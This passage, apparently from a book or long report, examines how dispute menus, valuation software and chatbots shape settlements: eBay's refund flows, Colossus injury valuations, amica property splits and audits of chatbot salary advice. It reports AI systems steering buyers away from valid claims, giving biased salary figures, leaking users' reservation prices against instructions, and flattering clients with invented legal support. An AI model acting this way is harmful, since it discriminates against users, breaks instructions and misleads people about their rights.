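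The seller of the lamp can now add tracking details, give a full refund or send a message. eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn't receive* lists these three options in that order on the Australian and Canadian sites. According to the Canadian version, he has to use the message option to offer a replacement. An older eBay page for Singapore listed a separate "Offer other solution" option, which covered exchanges and replacement parts.

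This small difference could change the deal. Say a second lamp would cost the seller $22 including postage, and the buyer values the lamp at $45. Compared with a $40 refund, a replacement saves him $18 and leaves her $5 better off. But a refund takes him a few clicks, while a replacement means sending two messages, a second parcel and new tracking details. He also has only three business days before she can ask eBay to step in. If eBay then orders a refund while the second lamp is in the post, he could lose both the money and the lamp. A seller who understands this has good reason to choose the refund, even though both would prefer the replacement.

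ChannelX's *3rd September eBay Money Back Guarantee policy changes* (2020) reported that eBay was cutting the seller's time to respond from eight calendar days to three business days. The shorter deadline gets buyers their money sooner but leaves less time to work out anything unusual.

On its Australian site, eBay automatically replies for the seller if he bought the postage label through eBay and posted the parcel on time, the carrier scanned it before the latest estimated delivery date, and the order cost no more than $750. He then owes no refund even if the lamp never arrives, which removes his main financial reason to negotiate.

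### What silence means

If the seller ignores the request and has provided no proof of delivery, eBay may refund the buyer and charge the seller. If the buyer does nothing further, she may get no refund. She has 21 business days from opening the request to ask eBay to step in, and could miss that deadline if she keeps waiting for the lamp to arrive. Schmitz (2016) cites inertia as a reason consumers fail to pursue claims in court or arbitration, and here it would help the seller. The Australian rules partly protect the buyer by letting eBay step in unasked when there is no valid tracking.

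eBay and SquareTrade have assigned quite different meanings to silence:

| Who doesn't respond | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Seller, when a buyer reports a missing item | eBay refunds the buyer and charges the seller |
| Buyer, after reporting a missing item | She loses the right to ask eBay for a ruling |
| Winning bidder, when a seller reports non-payment | The seller gives the bidder a strike |
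| Buyer, when a seller says they agreed to cancel a sale | eBay treats the cancellation as suspect |
| Reviewer, in a SquareTrade feedback case | The case becomes eligible for withdrawal of the review |

The cancellation rule is the only one here that clearly requires active consent. eBay introduced it because some sellers completed a sale, kept the money and reported a cancellation to get their fees back. Silence would have been a poor sign of agreement, since a buyer might not know the seller had reported a cancellation.

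The process for unpaid auction bids has a less visible default. Bidders can appeal against a strike by explaining why it was a mistake. Rule reveals that eBay automatically granted every first appeal without telling bidders that it would, so their explanations had no effect on the result. First appeals made up 98% of the total. This was a lenient way to handle millions of cases, but it means that a high success rate on appeal is not evidence that the original strikes were wrong.

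### Agreeing in the shadow of a ruling

A seller who clicks "Refund the buyer" agrees to the refund knowing what eBay will probably decide if he refuses. If he has no tracking, he can expect to lose the full $40. Suppose the buyer would give up $3 to avoid waiting for the ruling, and the seller would pay $5 extra to avoid a mark on his record. Both would then accept any settlement from $37 to $45, and clicking the refund button settles the case at $40.

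If tracking shows that the carrier delivered the lamp, the buyer's expected award is zero, and the most the seller would pay falls to about $5. This may happen even if a thief took the parcel from the doorstep. The platform's evidence rule therefore lowers the whole bargaining range by $40 before either person writes anything.

Ratings can also change what sellers agree to. An eBay guide for sellers in Malaysia warns that slow replies can irreparably damage their feedback score and "defect rate". That risk gives sellers a reason to be helpful, but also exposes them to threats. Rule recounts that some car buyers admitted a vehicle matched its description and still demanded something extra for not leaving a bad rating. The sellers, who sold few cars and expected a bad rating to cost them more than $1,000 in lost sales, gave in more often than not.

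eBay responded in its car division with an independent review of disputed ratings. An attempt to extract excessive value became one of the grounds for discounting a rating. But filing cost $130, which made sense for a car seller and would be absurd for someone selling a $40 lamp. That seller might refund a buyer who had received the lamp, simply to protect his score, and the case would look like an amicable settlement.

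### What the success figures measure

Rule estimates that about 1% of eBay purchases go wrong, or more than 60 million disputes a year. Del Duca and colleagues report that tens of millions of cases a year go through the unpaid-bid process, which involves little negotiation in the usual sense.

Success rates also depend heavily on which cases they include. SquareTrade's *Effective Dispute Resolution* advertised more than 150,000 cases a year and a 90% success rate "for completed cases", but didn't give the share of cases completed. If that share were, hypothetically, 40%, only 360 of every 1,000 cases filed would have succeeded. eBay's own flow could approach a 100% resolution rate by design, since Rule's team wanted it to produce a result for every problem reported.

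Even an accurate 100% resolution rate wouldn't show that buyers and sellers got the terms they would have chosen. The lamp case counts as resolved whether the seller sends a replacement that both prefer, gives a refund because a replacement was too much trouble, or is charged by eBay after missing an email. Before launch, eBay tested its screens on outsiders while up to fifteen staff watched from behind a one-way mirror, "eagerly rooting for them to click on the right link". But eBay was checking whether the screens confused people, and these tests wouldn't reveal whether a different list of remedies would have led to different agreements.

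Rule's *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* describes an analysis of several hundred thousand accounts that were active in one month. His team divided each buyer's spending in the following three months by their spending in the previous three. The ratio was about 108% for buyers who had filed no dispute and 114% for those who had. It was also 114% for buyers who won outright and highest, at 117%, for those who reached an amicable agreement with the seller. Buyers who lost also had a higher ratio than those who had not filed. Only buyers whose cases took more than six weeks had a lower ratio than the non-filers.

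Rule concludes that going through the dispute process makes buyers trust the site and spend more. That may be true, but his "backward-looking A/B test" lacks the random assignment that makes an A/B test informative. People who buy more are more likely to run into a problem. At a rate of one problem per 100 purchases, someone who buys ten items in a month has nearly a 10% chance of at least one problem, compared with about 2% for someone who buys two. Buyers who had just started using eBay heavily would therefore be overrepresented among those who filed, and their spending might have risen anyway. Buyers who spent their refunds on another item would also raise the measured spending.

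The difference between 117% and 114% is even harder to interpret, because disputes that end amicably are probably milder to begin with. Later spending measures what the process is worth to eBay, not whether the refund was fair to the seller, whose later behaviour Rule doesn't report. But Rule gives a persuasive reason for distrusting satisfaction surveys. Buyers were satisfied only if they won, so eBay could temporarily raise the scores by paying more claims.

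eBay also changed its listing form to ask sellers for their return window and who would pay the return postage, and it showed these terms more prominently to buyers. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the following quarter. Rule had no control group and so can't exclude other causes, but the change plausibly explains the drop. This suggests that eBay can sometimes do more about disputes before a purchase than through any menu of remedies afterwards.

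Friedman, Lisco (who worked for SquareTrade) and colleagues analysed data from online mediation and found that cases were less likely to settle when people expressed anger, partly because it provoked anger in return. This outside evidence fits Rule's decision to remove the buyer's text box. But the people who wrote angrily may also have had worse problems or more stubborn opponents, so their words may not explain the whole difference. The complainant's anger didn't reduce the chance of settlement when the person responding was especially vulnerable, perhaps because someone with a lot to lose settles whatever the tone. That is another reason not to treat settlement as proof of satisfaction with the terms.

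### Offers before a sale

eBay also hosts bargaining before a purchase. Under its Best Offer option, a buyer can propose less than the asking price, and the seller can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. This produces a detailed record of who offered what. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026), a study of an online consumer marketplace in Japan, notes that economists use such data from eBay and similar sites to compare theories of bargaining. It also emphasises equilibrium effects, meaning that each side's offers depend on how it expects the other to behave.

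These effects make it harder to measure the influence of a platform's suggested price. Suppose a site starts advising buyers to offer $34 for $40 lamps. Sellers who notice might raise the asking price to $47, and a buyer who follows the same proportional advice would then offer $40. If accepted, her offer would look like a 15% discount but save her nothing compared with the original price. Records of offers can't separate the suggestion's influence on buyers from sellers' response to it unless something other than the traders' own choices determines who sees the suggestion. Showing it to randomly chosen buyers would reveal its immediate influence, but the site would have to vary it across whole groups of listings to learn how sellers adapt.

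### An AI assistant in the returns menu

In late 2026 eBay was replacing its standard return form for some buyers with an AI assistant that asks questions and suggests answers. The lamp buyer might meet it if she received the wrong lamp. The reason she gives for a return largely determines her rights. According to eBay's Canadian guidance, if the item doesn't match its description, the seller has to refund or replace it, and if he doesn't respond, he may have to refund her without getting it back. On the Australian site, eBay automatically accepts most return requests that meet the terms of its guarantee or the seller's own policy. But if she has changed her mind, a seller who doesn't accept returns can refuse.

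*eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse* (Morton, 2026) collects complaints that the assistant blurs the distinction between items that aren't as described and buyer remorse. One buyer ordered a men's jacket and received a women's. They reported selecting "Not as Described", finding no suitable reason among the assistant's suggestions and choosing the closest, which was about fit. The seller refused the return, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour. When the same buyer tried the process with a spray product, the suggested reasons included a defective nozzle but also "No longer need it", even though the buyer had already said the item wasn't as described.

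Morton's evidence consists of posts and screenshots from a small number of users, some of whom were testing the assistant without submitting a request. It can't show how often buyers lose valid claims this way or whether eBay intended the result, but it does show how the loss can happen. Buyers who couldn't or didn't want to upload photos saw a button labelled "Continue under seller's policy". According to Morton, the screen didn't clearly explain that pressing it might mean giving up the guarantee. One user who took this route reached a summary that gave the reason for the return as "No longer needed".

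The menu can also influence how a buyer gets her money back. *eBay Tweaks Buyer Return Options To Allow Refunds To A Gift Card* (Morton) describes a return screen where a buyer sending back an unwanted item could choose an eBay gift card instead of a refund to the original payment method. The screen warned that a refund to a payment card might take three to five days. The warning is useful to a buyer in a hurry, but choosing the gift card commits the money to another purchase on eBay.

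## Software that proposes the settlement figure: injury claims and separating couples

When a parcel goes missing, eBay can refund the purchase price. There is no such price for a sore neck or for ten years of raising children while a partner earned a salary, so people settling these matters need another source for a figure, and software now supplies some of them. Colossus has recommended values for injury claims to American insurers since the early 1990s. amica, a service backed by the Australian government, has suggested property splits to separating couples since 2020. Both partners can see amica's suggestion, but an injured claimant never sees the figure from Colossus.

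### From a medical file to a dollar range

*Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), written for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, describes Colossus in detail. Mark Romano had been the top Colossus expert at Allstate, a large American insurer. The paper is well informed but one-sided.

An adjuster, who assesses and negotiates claims for the insurer, works through a series of screens, choosing from about 600 injury codes and entering details such as treatments, medication, restricted movement, gaps in treatment and any permanent impairment. The adjuster also selects a prognosis code, which can greatly change the result. For example, one code means that the patient has recovered, and another means that she still has symptoms and needs more treatment.

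According to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which includes the full agreement between Allstate and state regulators, about 10,000 rules then convert the entries into "trauma severity points", and a curve converts the points into dollars. The curve covers only general damages, which are mainly for pain and suffering. The adjuster enters medical bills, lost wages and the claimant's share of the blame by hand, and the program does the arithmetic.

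Suppose Colossus values a driver's whiplash at up to $6,000. She also has $4,000 in medical bills and lost wages, which brings the total to $10,000. If the adjuster decides she was 10% to blame for the crash, the total falls to $9,000. The low end of the range is usually 20% below the high end, so the adjuster sees a range of $7,200 to $9,000.

### How an insurer tunes the curve

The insurer decides how many dollars each level of severity is worth. It first asks experienced adjusters to agree on values for hypothetical injuries. It then runs a sample of settled claims through Colossus and compares the results with what it actually paid. Allstate repeated this comparison every 12 to 18 months and had 119 tuning regions by 2010. The main measure is the payment rate:

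Payment rate = total paid on settled claims ÷ total recommended by Colossus

Under the 2010 agreement, Allstate was to aim for a rate of 1.00 and generally adjust the curve if the rate was below 0.98 or above 1.02.

An insurer that wants to pay less can lower the curve. A 20% cut would reduce the driver's general damages from $6,000 to $4,800 and the top of her range from $9,000 to $7,920. Romano and Hunter also describe less obvious methods, such as leaving jury verdicts and expensive settlements out of the sample. If Colossus recommended $10,000 for each of ten claims, and nine settled at that amount and the tenth at $16,000, the payment rate is 1.06 and the recommendations should rise. Without the tenth claim, the rate is 1.00 and the recommendations stay the same. Allstate's 2010 procedure flags settlements at least 50% above or below the recommendation for possible removal, but allows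 removal only if factors outside Colossus significantly influenced the payment.

Even honest tuning is partly circular, because adjusters see Colossus's earlier recommendations when they negotiate the settlements in the sample. If they pay 95% of the recommendation on average, the payment rate is 0.95 and the insurer lowers the curve. If they keep doing so, five rounds of tuning would cut the recommendations by 23%. Claimants who hold out for more could slow or reverse this decline, and there is no evidence that it happened at Allstate. But comparing Colossus with recent settlements can't show whether those settlements were already too low.

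### A limit on the adjuster

At Allstate, a second employee, the evaluation consultant, reviews the file, discusses it with the adjuster and sets an "Evaluation Range". The adjuster negotiates within that range unless new information or other circumstances justify a different value. Some insurers bound adjusters more directly to Colossus's figures. Romano and Hunter quote the insurer Westfield's notes on its competitors. According to those notes, Ohio Casualty required adjusters to stay within Colossus's range, which the industry called the "hammer" approach, and Motorist Mutual required them to get a supervisor's approval to exceed the top figure.

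Colossus affects the maximum that the adjuster can pay, and so the insurer's reservation value in the negotiation. It doesn't act as an anchor on the driver, because she never sees its figure. Suppose the driver would rather sue than accept less than $8,500. She and an adjuster who can pay $9,000 have room to settle. If the insurer lowers the limit to $7,920, they can't settle unless somebody authorises more. If she would accept $7,000, they can still settle, but probably for less than before, and she won't know that the limit has changed.

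Adjusters can resist the software's figure to some extent. ISO, which sold a rival program called Claims Outcome Advisor, told potential customers that adjusters learned to answer Colossus's questions in whatever way produced the figure they needed. ISO's program recorded repeated attempts and could alert a supervisor. ISO's parent company, Verisk, still sells this kind of software. Its *Advancing Bodily Injury Claims Through Continuous Innovation* advertises a summary screen that shows adjusters recommended ranges.

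Claimants have taken insurers to court for using Colossus in bad faith, meaning in breach of their duty to handle claims fairly. Claims Journal's *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must* (2013) concludes from two cases, *Kosierowski* and *Milhone*, that an adjuster's freedom to leave the range also matters in such disputes. It adds that most claims will fall within the range anyway, and that choosing a different value inside it is no defence.

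### What regulators found at Allstate

Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led an examination of Allstate that began in March 2009 and covered its injury claims since the mid-1990s. The examiners reviewed more than a million pages of documents, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees and obtained data on nearly two million claims. They found that Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and resolved more than 90% of those within the Evaluation Range. The consultant set that range, so the 90% figure doesn't show how closely payments followed Colossus. The regulators found no evidence of a rule requiring staff to settle within a range of Colossus's value.

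Their main conclusion was that they "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". They also found no evidence of impropriety in any particular tuning, but wanted closer supervision and a uniform method for deciding how many claims to use in each region. The public announcement was more critical. According to Automotive Fleet's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Settlement Over Claims Handling*, the investigation found that Allstate had failed to tune Colossus consistently across its regions. A New York official told National Underwriter's online news service that the program had been a "black box to regulators" (article also carried by PropertyCasualty360, 2010).

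The conclusion about underpayment is weaker than it sounds. The original plan allowed for a third phase to review individual claim files, but the regulators decided it was unnecessary. The agreement therefore makes no finding about the payment of any particular claim. The examiners would have needed those files to compare adjusters' entries with medical records and see whether adjusters routinely entered milder injuries than doctors had diagnosed.

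Insurance Journal reported that 45 states took part in the settlement. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. It paid $10 million to the regulators, mostly for training examiners, and none to claimants. It agreed to audit its tuning of Colossus and its data entry, and not to give adjusters or consultants incentives to settle above or below Colossus's value. Romano and Hunter object that this ban doesn't cover the superiors of those adjusters and consultants, many of whom could earn bonuses.

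Allstate also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. The standard letter calls the recommendation "only one factor among many" but doesn't disclose the figure. Romano and Hunter wanted claimants to receive the program's report on their injuries as well.

### Savings without a controlled study

Colossus's sellers were much more willing to talk about lower payments. Romano and Hunter quote records from a class action against insurers and software vendors. In one slide, Computer Sciences Corporation, which sold Colossus, put average savings at 19.8%. According to an internal Allstate memo, the company had at one point tuned Colossus to about 20% below what its regions had been paying on average. ISO, which was promoting a rival product, thought the savings shrank to between 1% and 7% over time.

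These records are good evidence that insurers bought Colossus to reduce payments and that Allstate at one point set it to recommend less, but they don't show how much less claimants received. Computer Sciences Corporation described its trials as independently controlled, but the excerpts include no comparison group. One of State Auto's methods was to compare average payments before and after it installed Colossus, but other things may have changed too. A saving also isn't necessarily an underpayment, since an insurer might have been paying too much before. Nobody has published a controlled study of how Colossus affects final settlements.

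### A split that both partners can see

The Legal Services Commission of South Australia runs amica for couples who separate on fairly good terms. Both partners enter their assets, debts and contributions, including time spent looking after children. According to amica's *A smart and simple way to separate*, the software also takes into account the length of the relationship, each person's age, health and earnings, future childcare and future needs.

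Accounts differ on what amica's suggestion is based on. In 2020, Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets* reported that it considered both the agreements similar couples commonly reached and how courts generally handled such disputes. In *Low-cost online tool 'amica' assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, describes 1,300 scenarios informed by court cases and tested by legal aid lawyers. Private agreements and court decisions could lead to different splits, because a court tries to divide property fairly, whereas a couple's agreement may reflect that one of them couldn't afford to keep arguing. amica's explanation lists the factors but not their weights, so a couple can't work out how much two years of childcare, for example, changed the suggestion.

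A sample screen in amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* shows a suggested split of 45% ($450,000) for the user and 55% ($550,000) for a former partner called Sam, described as based on "how lawyers would handle a case like yours". The user can accept the split and send it to Sam, or change it and explain why. Once the two agree on percentages, they decide what happens to each item.

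A user can accept the suggested split with a click, but changing it means justifying the change to a former partner. Someone who accepts to avoid writing an awkward message could lose $10,000 for each percentage point in this example. The suggestion is also the starting point for any negotiation, and Korobkin's law students tended to favour whichever term was the starting point, though it is unknown whether separating couples do the same.

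One safeguard is that a lawyer checks the quality of every suggested division, according to Rowland, although this isn't the same as advising either partner. According to amica's *Money and property*, a property agreement made through the service isn't binding. The couple can make it binding by applying for consent orders, which a court grants only if it finds the agreement fair. This could stop a very lopsided split, but a court might consider both a 45% share and a 50% share fair.

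Since 2023–24, people have also been able to use a free version, amica one, without involving their former partner. Legal Aid WA says it gives an estimated range based on the user's own finances and an estimate of the other person's. This can be particularly useful to people experiencing family violence, for whom Rowland considers the full service unsuitable. But it also makes a neutral aid one-sided. A man who first sees a range of 50% to 60% may feel cheated when the full version suggests 48%, and his former partner may not know why.

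### What happened after the suggestion

The Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) gives these national figures for amica:

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested asset divisions | 585 | 584 | 642 |
| Property or parenting agreements | 339 | 405 | 267 |

In the last year, suggestions rose by 10% while agreements fell by 34%. The report doesn't explain the fall. The second row includes parenting agreements, so it can't show what share of couples agreed about property after receiving a suggested split.

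The Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *amica secures funding to continue growth* (2025) provides figures for a rough estimate of that share. By July 2025, more than 6,000 users had reached a suggested division, and couples had created over 600 property agreements and over 700 consent orders. If the 6,000 are individual partners, as seems likely from the yearly figures, about 3,000 couples received a suggestion and at most roughly 43% of them created one of these documents. If the 6,000 are couples, the share is at most about 22%. Both percentages are upper limits because some couples create both documents. The rest may have settled elsewhere, stopped negotiating or still been undecided.

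These figures don't include how many couples agreed to the suggested split. Even if most did, some might have reached the same split anyway, especially if amica accurately predicts what lawyers would recommend. The annual report quotes a government-commissioned review that praised amica for extending legal help to more people, but the review's praise doesn't measure amica's effect on settlements. As with Colossus, there is no published controlled study of that effect.

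### Hidden and disclosed figures

| | Colossus at Allstate | amica |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the figure | The insurer's staff | Both partners |
| Who sets it | The insurer, with the vendor's help | A public legal aid service |
| What people learn about its basis | Claimants learn that the insurer may use Colossus | Couples learn the factors but not their weights |
| Independent advice | A claimant can hire a lawyer, who doesn't see the figure either | Each partner can hire a lawyer, who can see the suggestion |

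Disclosing Colossus's range might not help every claimant. If the driver knew that the adjuster could pay $9,000, she would have little reason to accept $7,500. But if she had planned to ask for $15,000, the range might persuade her that her claim was worth much less. The program's report on her injuries would be more clearly useful, because she or her lawyer could spot a wrong prognosis code and ask the adjuster to correct it.

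amica's users can already question each other's entries and reject the suggested split. They may still find it hard to tell when they should. Someone who would have received 50% in court may not think to challenge a suggestion of 45% from a government-backed service, particularly if neither partner has a lawyer.

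## Chatbot advice on what to ask for: salaries and legal claims

Insurers set Colossus's figures and a public legal service sets amica's, but anyone can ask a chatbot for a figure of their own. Suppose an engineer with a job offer asks one what salary to request. It suggests $120,000, and she makes that her opening demand. The number may change what she thinks she is worth, and it may also anchor the employer's counteroffer. The employer doesn't know where the number came from.

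A chatbot's errors matter more than a friend's because so many people ask it the same thing. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that Americans send ChatGPT nearly three million messages a day about pay. Suppose 10,000 women ask what salary to request, and each answer is typically $5,000 too high or too low at random, plus another $1,000 too low because the user is a woman. None of them could easily notice the $1,000 shortfall. Across all 10,000 answers, the random errors nearly cancel out, to an average of around $50, but the shortfall still averages $1,000, so together the women ask for $10 million less.

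### The same job, a different applicant

Researchers audit chatbots for such errors by asking the same question many times, changing a detail about the user and comparing the answers. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, sent 395,200 questions to four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024. In half of them, the user was a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a Program Manager II in the San Francisco Bay Area. The prompt gave a degree subject, a university and the user's pronouns, asked what the opening offer should be and told ChatGPT to reply with only that figure. The other half asked the same question from the hiring manager's side. The researchers sent each version 7,600 different prompts, including controls that left a detail out, and repeated each prompt 13 times.

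| Change to the prompt | Average increase in the suggested salary, by version |
|---|---|
| "He/him" instead of "she/her", employee asking | $783 to $1,324 |
| Employee asking instead of employer | $4,321 to $22,907 |
| Harvard instead of the University of Phoenix | $10,333 to $13,741 |
| Computer science instead of history | $13,439 to $27,922 |

The gender gap was small, at about 1% of salary, but it favoured the same gender in all four versions when the employee asked. When the hiring manager asked, the difference between "he" and "she" was at most $551, favoured women in two versions and was never statistically significant. Leaving pronouns out made more difference in the two GPT-3.5 versions, which suggested over $2,300 more to a woman who stated her pronouns than to someone who stated none.

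The choice of version mattered far more than gender. GPT-4o suggested $30,426 more to employees on average than the newer GPT-3.5 version, which was then available to anyone without an account. A registered user who ran out of free GPT-4o questions got GPT-3.5 instead, so the same person could receive very different advice later the same day. (The article's text gives smaller gaps between versions than its table, but the table agrees with its other results.)

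ChatGPT's suggested salaries didn't always have much to do with the labour market. On average, the four versions suggested $1,397 more for a graduate of Hogwarts, the wizarding school in Harry Potter, than for someone who named no university, but only $213 more for a graduate of the University of California, Los Angeles. Some variation by degree could be reasonable, since employers may pay for one, though all these candidates were up for the same job.

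*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. In each prompt, a user applying for a junior or senior specialist job in Denver in 2024, in one of five fields, stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked what base salary to request as an "initial negotiation offer". The researchers ran each combination 30 times and compared the suggested salaries in pairs, such as men with women or expatriates with refugees. Of 400 pairs, 111 differed significantly, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Women and refugees tended to get lower figures, and expatriates higher ones.

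The researchers then combined the traits with the highest and lowest average figures. A "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. The dollar amounts are plotted but not listed, so these counts show how often the advice differed but not by how much. Few people would mention all of these traits in one question, but a chatbot with memory may already have them from earlier conversations. A standard knowledge test would have missed the problem, because only 5 of 720 comparisons differed significantly when the researchers gave the models similar identities and asked them multiple-choice questions.

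### Newer models and other terms

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four more recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 80,000 questions about candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four still recommended higher target salaries for men. The gap averaged $5,820, ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

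These gaps are larger than those in the ChatGPT audit, but models haven't necessarily become more biased, because Born and colleagues asked about different jobs, signalled gender through names and requested a target instead of an opening offer. They also tested 6,000 open-ended questions modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach. The advised figure was still $2,408 higher for men on average, so asking for a single number doesn't fully explain the gap.

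The models also gave men and women different advice on what to negotiate. When they ranked 25 terms by importance, they put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. The prompts didn't mention children or preferences. The differences largely matched how 500 American adults separately rated the terms as suited to a breadwinner or a caregiver.

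This could affect a deal even if the salary advice were identical. A woman who doesn't think to ask for stock options won't find out whether the employer would have agreed, and she can't see what the chatbot would have recommended to a man. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is discrimination, even if the models correctly predict what women want on average. The chatbot also doesn't need to rely on an average, since it could ask her what she wants.

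### Large gaps and consistent gaps

Nair and colleagues audited nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 39,150 prompts about work in India's technology sector. In the prompts, users asked what salary or raise to expect, what to charge for freelance work, or what counter-offer to make to an employer. The researchers changed one detail about the user at a time, such as caste, religion, disability or whether the user came from a city or a village. Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. Urban or rural location made the most difference in most models.

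That average ignores the direction of each difference. If a model suggests 2.4 million rupees to a city dweller and 2 million to a villager, the gap is 18%. If it reverses the figures when the user words the question differently, the gap is still 18%, but neither group has lost out overall. So the researchers also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, though its average gap was only 12%. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gaps and the least consistent rankings.

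An erratic 38% gap is clearly worse for one person choosing a counter-offer, but a smaller gap that always goes the same way may do more damage to a whole group because it doesn't cancel out. The direction also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave women lower figures than the average across gender identities, while Kimi K2.5 gave men lower figures, so a consistent gap in one model's advice may partly offset the gap in another's.

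### From different advice to different pay

These audits show that advice differs, but none followed anyone into a negotiation, so they don't show that the people who receive it end up with different salaries. Suppose a man's opening demand is $15,915 higher than a woman's, which is the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's average targets for men and women. If each extra dollar demanded added 32 cents to the salary, the rate at which the tip raised prices in Bottom and Paese's truck experiment, he would earn about $5,100 a year more than she would.

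The real difference could be much smaller, or zero if the employer pays a fixed rate for the job. Users may ignore the suggestion or check it against published salaries, and a very high demand might lose someone the offer. The employer may also be using a chatbot. If both sides had followed GPT-4o's advice in the 2024 audit, their opening figures would have been about $22,000 apart, and nobody knows what salary they would have agreed on.

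### Where models place their offers

Advice can be poor even if every user gets the same figure. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) each negotiated against itself 100 times.

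| Negotiating in ordinary language | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's anchor | $230,500 | $225,000 |
| Seller's anchor | $229,500 | $226,500 to $228,000 |
| Median price | $230,000 | $225,000 to $228,500 |

A buyer who copied these models would aim for the lowest price the seller could accept, which might work well unless the seller took offence. A seller who copied them would give away much of the bargaining range before the buyer had argued for anything. When selling, three of the models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. Anyone who tells a chatbot their reservation value should check that the chatbot's draft doesn't reveal it.

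The figures need some care, though, because Shah and colleagues' "anchor" comes from a curve fitted to all of a negotiator's offers and is nearer to the centre of those offers than to the first one. The buyer prompts they print for a later experiment set a target price of $225,000. If the main experiment used the same target, the model buyers may have followed it, and their offers would be little evidence of where they would open without one.

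The later experiment gives a better reason not to copy a model's figure. It varied how badly each side needed a deal. When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $232,500 both when the seller could wait and when the seller had to sell during a recession. A sensible adviser would recommend different opening prices in those two situations.

Shah and colleagues tested only four small models, which isn't enough to establish their conclusion that better models don't negotiate better. Nair and colleagues asked larger and newer models for counter-offers to low, fair and generous job offers. But they compared the answers across users' identities, not with what people would have asked for, so their audit doesn't show whether newer models suggest more sensible opening requests.

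### When a valuation prevents a settlement

Suppose a British employee has lost her job and would probably win £10,000 at a tribunal, while her employer would pay up to £14,000 to avoid the hearing. If a chatbot advises her to open at £30,000, she can still come down and settle for £12,000. But if it persuades her that the tribunal would award £30,000, her reservation value (the least she will accept) may rise above £14,000, leaving no amount that both sides would agree to.

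In November 2026, Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reported lawyers' complaints that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, brings irrelevant or inaccurate case law into disputes and makes clients second-guess their lawyers. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* describes employees who refuse reasonable early offers made through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, because a chatbot has convinced them that their claims are strong and valuable. The International Bar Association's *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* says claimants now send long replies within hours, which strains HR staff and erodes goodwill just when a settlement might be possible. Personnel Today cites a BBC report that mediators have also struggled with inflated expectations.

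This testimony doesn't show how many settlements chatbots have prevented. A lawyer will remember the client who turned down a good offer because of ChatGPT, but may never hear about the one who accepted an offer because of it. Employers' lawyers may also describe a claim as inflated when the claimant has merely learned what it is worth. Still, the accounts agree with each other and have a plausible explanation. In Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, a lawyer points out that employees give the chatbot only their side, and says it often exaggerates both the employer's wrongdoing and the likely award.

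Some evidence supports that explanation. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several turns, checks models' advice against the court record. It found that models could adopt a client's version of events without testing it, and even invent legal support for it. But flattering advice doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model measurably flattered users and endorsed their initial views, yet its advice tended to improve their judgement across a broad set of tasks. The paper acknowledges that such sycophancy could do more harm in matters closely tied to people's identity. A dispute with a former employer might well be one of them.

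A chatbot's valuation can also help end a deadlock. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* recounts a dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 from a lease guarantor who would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and got $275,000. He kept it secret but asked both sides whether they would accept it if they remained deadlocked. They agreed, resumed talks and settled at $270,000. Neither side had seen the number, so it couldn't have anchored them directly, although Sankary knew it and might have influenced them. The prospect of having to accept an unknown figure may have been enough to make both sides compromise.

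## Advisers, coaches and agents: what changes as people hand over control

An engineer who asks a chatbot what salary to request can ignore its answer, but she loses that choice if software makes the request for her. So even if an aid's advice stays the same, how far it can steer an agreement depends partly on how much control people keep.

### The same AI in three roles

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this on 243 people, who traded coloured chips online in groups of three. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had designed the game to compare human traders with AI ones in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*.

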